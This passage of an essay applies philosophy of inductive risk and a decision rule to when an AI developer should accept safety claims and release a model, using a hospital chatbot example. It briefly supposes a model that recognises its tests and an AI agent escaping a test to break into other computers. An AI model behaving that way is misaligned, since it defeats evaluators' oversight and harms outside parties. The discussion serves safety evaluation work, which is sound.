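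The hospital would still have to test its own claim. The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI are looking for sabotage, loss of control and a dangerous acceleration of research, and a clean report on all three would provide almost no evidence of how often a chatbot endorses a dangerous combination of drugs. The hospital has a supply of real questions from its pharmacists, which the embedded assessors lack. It could give an unpublished sample of these to a second hospital, whose pharmacists would put them to the chatbot and mark the answers, under a written agreement that they may publish whatever they find.

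## How much warrant is enough to accept a safety claim and release the model?

Suppose the second hospital's pharmacists get no dangerous answers from the chatbot. The first hospital now has more reason to think the chatbot is safe. But whether it is 90 or 97 per cent confident, it still has to make a yes-or-no decision about using the chatbot.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. Belief comes in degrees and is involuntary, while acceptance is a choice. In the definition that *Mind and Supermind* quotes, people accept a claim when they adopt a policy of using it as a premise for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. A hospital that accepts that its chatbot is safe might stop asking pharmacists to check every answer against a textbook, even if some staff still have doubts.

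Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The hospital might accept that the chatbot is safe for pharmacists, who would notice many of its mistakes, but not for patients at home.

Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he holds that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate (roughly, that it is right about everything people can observe). In his sense, an engineer could accept the theory that the chatbot has an honest character while believing only that the theory fits the chatbot's answers. That wouldn't commit the hospital to using the chatbot, so the decision to release a model involves acceptance in Cohen's sense.

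Accepting claims, in the sense of treating them as given, also has stricter logical requirements than believing them. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén discusses the view that people are justified in believing a claim if their confidence in it exceeds some threshold, such as 90 per cent. Two independent claims at 94 per cent would each qualify, but the claim that both are true would not, because its probability is only 88 per cent. Dellsén concludes that people need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but that they must accept everything that follows from the claims they treat as given when trying to understand something. A developer that releases a model similarly relies on all its safety claims at once, so it can be confident enough in each one and still not be confident enough that they are all true to release the model.

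### How bad would a mistake be?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't decide whether to accept a hypothesis without making an ethical judgement. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

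Rudner wondered what probability Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The account is second-hand, but it gives the kind of figure that Rudner wanted scientists to state openly.

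Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about the cost of error, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both the same probability and let each decide what to do.

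Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which takes another value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't match how science is practised. Textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without saying how probable they are.

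Jeffrey's argument is stronger for an AI model than for a vaccine, because people use the same model to plan holidays and to check prescriptions, and no single verdict of "safe" suits every use. But the argument assumes that whoever uses the probability also bears the risk, or is at least responsible for the person who does. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, that company had no chance to see the probability and refuse the risk.

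### Choices that the final figure hides

Douglas answers Jeffrey differently in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that before scientists can report a probability, they make choices in which the consequences of error matter, and the people who use the result usually can't see those choices.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied on it to set limits. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They reported a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not readily agree about the slides, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after their count.

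A pathologist may make dioxin look safer than it is by counting every doubtful growth as harmless, or more dangerous by counting them all as cancer. Douglas argues that pathologists should therefore consider which mistake would do more harm. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce bias, but at the two higher doses the pathologists could tell from the visible liver damage. The study had about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1 per cent rise in cancer. Countries also interpreted the results differently, and those that assumed dioxin was harmless below some dose set limits about 100 times higher than those that assumed no dose was completely safe.

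Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence. Wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is, and when scientists have almost no chance of being wrong, they gain little by considering the consequences of error.

AI evaluators face similar choices, starting with where to set the pass mark. Suppose an acceptable chatbot gives 1 dangerous answer in 3,000 and an unacceptable one gives 1 in 600.

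| Questions asked | Dangerous answers allowed | Chance that the acceptable chatbot fails | Chance that the unacceptable chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 63% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 6,000 | 5 | 2% | 7% |

Statistics cannot determine which of the first two pass marks is better. The stricter one suits somebody who cares most about poisoned patients, and the other suits somebody who also cares about losing a useful chatbot. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright 2019) defends Rudner's kind of argument on the grounds that no formal method can resolve such trade-offs. It replies to Brian MacGillivray, who thinks risk assessment should stay free of such value judgements. A longer test can reduce both error rates below those in the second row, but somebody has to decide whether that is worth the cost.

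The evaluators also need a rule for scoring doubtful answers. Suppose that 2 of 3,000 answers are clearly dangerous and another 10 endorse a risky drug combination but tell the pharmacist to monitor the patient. The failure rate is 1 in 1,500 if the evaluators count the doubtful answers as safe, and 1 in 250 if they count them as dangerous. Jeffrey has a good reply here, because the evaluators can publish both figures and let the hospital choose.

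They can't do the same with the effort they put into eliciting harmful behaviour. A team that spends a week attacking a model doesn't know what it would have found in a month. Readers of the first team's results for GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws couldn't have worked out how much better the model would do with another team's scaffolding. When a team stops, it judges that anything more it might find isn't worth the delay and expense.

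Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they have to report their results. An evaluator who has to call a risk either "low" or "moderate" must choose a word even when the risk is near the boundary, and can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm.

### A rule for releasing a model

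Jeffrey considers whether someone should skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and he would enjoy skating as much as he would hate a soaking, so he should skate. He can't limit his commitment to match his confidence, because if the ice breaks he will get the full soaking.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, B the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and L the loss if it is unsafe. If keeping the model back counts as zero, the expected value of releasing it is:

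(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when:

p < B / (B + L)

| Loss if unsafe, compared with benefit if safe | Release only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 45 times | 2.2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |

In the earlier example of a model that may recognise its tests, no number of clean trials could bring the chance that it was unsafe below 2.2 per cent. Such tests could justify releasing the model only if the loss were less than 45 times the benefit. If the loss were 1,000 times the benefit, the developer would need further evidence that is at least 22 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The result of the imaginary test of a model's internal activity was only 4.5 times as probable if the model was safe.

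The limit that Buck attributed to Compton implies that the loss would be about 330,000 times the benefit. That ratio seems far too low when the loss is the destruction of the Earth, though perhaps Compton was also thinking of the risk that Germany would build a bomb first.

Even when a model meets the condition, the developer may do better to test it further before releasing it. Suppose the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.2 per cent and the loss would be 20 times the benefit. Releasing it now has an expected value of about 0.54B. Suppose also that another round of testing would catch 80 per cent of unsafe models and flag no safe ones, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Testing first then has an expected value of about 0.79B.

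Unlike the skater, developers can also release a model to a few people and withdraw it if it goes wrong. This limits the loss while they learn more. Withdrawing the model doesn't work once they have published the weights, because other people will have copies, and it doesn't help with a harm that would be complete before anyone noticed.

The rule requires a probability, and people may disagree widely about what it is. Jeffrey considered an alternative that doesn't need one, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax would forbid releasing any model that could possibly do more harm than good. Jeffrey objected that it treats nature as a malicious opponent who cares what people want. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right but said that nobody had explained when. One plausible answer is when facing an intelligent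 opponent, and AI developers may have such opponents, including people who try to misuse a model and possibly the model itself. Even then, minimax doesn't account for how unlikely the worst outcome is.

### Whose benefit and whose loss?

The threshold under this rule depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is unsafe. Release is then justified for society only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 0.1 per cent. The developer receives half of the benefit but bears only 1 per cent of the loss, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Its own threshold is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 10), or about 4.8 per cent. A developer that is honest about its evidence could still release a model with a 3 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is 30 times the chance acceptable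 for society.

A developer can also err by being too cautious. If it had to pay for every harm while its users kept most of the benefit, it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. In either case, better testing won't solve the problem, because the developer is weighing the wrong gains and losses. This is a good reason to separate measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to tolerate, as Starr recommended for nuclear power.

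Rudner thought scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements. A developer could do this by publishing the highest chance of a model being unsafe that it would accept for release, and by listing whose losses it had counted. If it releases a model that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, it is acting as if the loss from an unsafe model would be less than 99 times the benefit of a safe one. The people who would suffer the loss could then argue about that figure.

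### Who has to prove what?

How much harm an error would do also affects what people should do while the evidence is still poor. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes some evidence that a reasonable person would find informative. This strictness makes scientific findings dependable but slow to arrive. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from human carbon dioxide emissions, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged.

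The post argues that being this slow about AI could get people killed. In 2025, AI tools improved faster than researchers could measure their effects. METR published a randomised trial that year in which tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When its researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI.

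Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. One post disagrees with them about the danger but has some sympathy with requiring scientific evidence for policy. In its view, governments that stopped requiring such evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful laws about AI.

Even people who accept this rule shouldn't treat weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A vendor that asks its chatbot only 20 questions, or none, can often truthfully report that it found no evidence of danger. But clean answers to 20 questions barely lower the chance that the chatbot is unsafe, and asking none doesn't lower it at all. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would call a system safe just because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it at release.

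If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to justify a law, a developer can't claim to know that the chance is below 0.1 per cent either.

The two sides could agree on more than they seem to, because passing a law and releasing a model are different decisions. A government should have strong evidence of harm before it bans a technology, since a mistaken ban would be expensive. Requiring developers to keep test records and show them to an inspector costs little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so a fairly small chance of danger can justify it. The records would also help settle the argument. A developer that calls its model safe should have to support that claim whatever the law requires.

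### Evidence in proportion to the harm

Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. Under the release rule, when the loss is much larger than the benefit, a tenfold increase in the loss lowers the threshold about tenfold, so the evidence has to be about ten times stronger. Irreversible harm deserves extra caution because nobody can correct the mistake or use what they learn from it.

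Navaie doesn't propose a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophic failure. He uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours only as an analogy, since AI researchers have no comparable record of past failures, no settled list of ways a model can fail, and no guarantee that models will keep behaving as they did before. He says researchers should treat any chance of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until they have exhaustively analysed and reduced it. This is a sensible instruction to keep looking, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop, because no test can show that the chance is zero.

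### Safe compared with what?

A developer may be able to avoid the hardest of these demands by claiming only that its model adds little to existing risks. Patients also come to harm without chatbots, though the rule has so far counted withholding the model as zero harm. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists, working alone, endorse a dangerous combination in 1 of every 1,000 answers. To show that the chatbot is no worse, the hospital needs about 3,000 answers without such an error, instead of the 300,000 needed for its original claim. If the chatbot is much better than the pharmacists, withholding it until someone has checked 300,000 answers would harm patients.

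The comparison has to cover total harm as well as the error rate. If the chatbot is so convenient that pharmacists ask it ten times as many questions, the same error rate will produce ten times as many dangerous answers. Different pharmacists also make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch an error, whereas a chatbot can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it.

A harmful baseline can also make a harmful model look acceptable, and the baseline can worsen with each release. Suppose each new model makes some catastrophe 10 per cent more likely than it was with the models already on sale. Each developer could say its own model added little, yet after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level. If developers had to compare every model with the risk at one fixed date, the increase would be obvious.

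The hospital should therefore measure its pharmacists' error rate before it starts using the chatbot. After a year of relying on the chatbot, they may have become worse at spotting dangerous drug combinations by themselves, which would make the chatbot look better than it should in a comparison made then.
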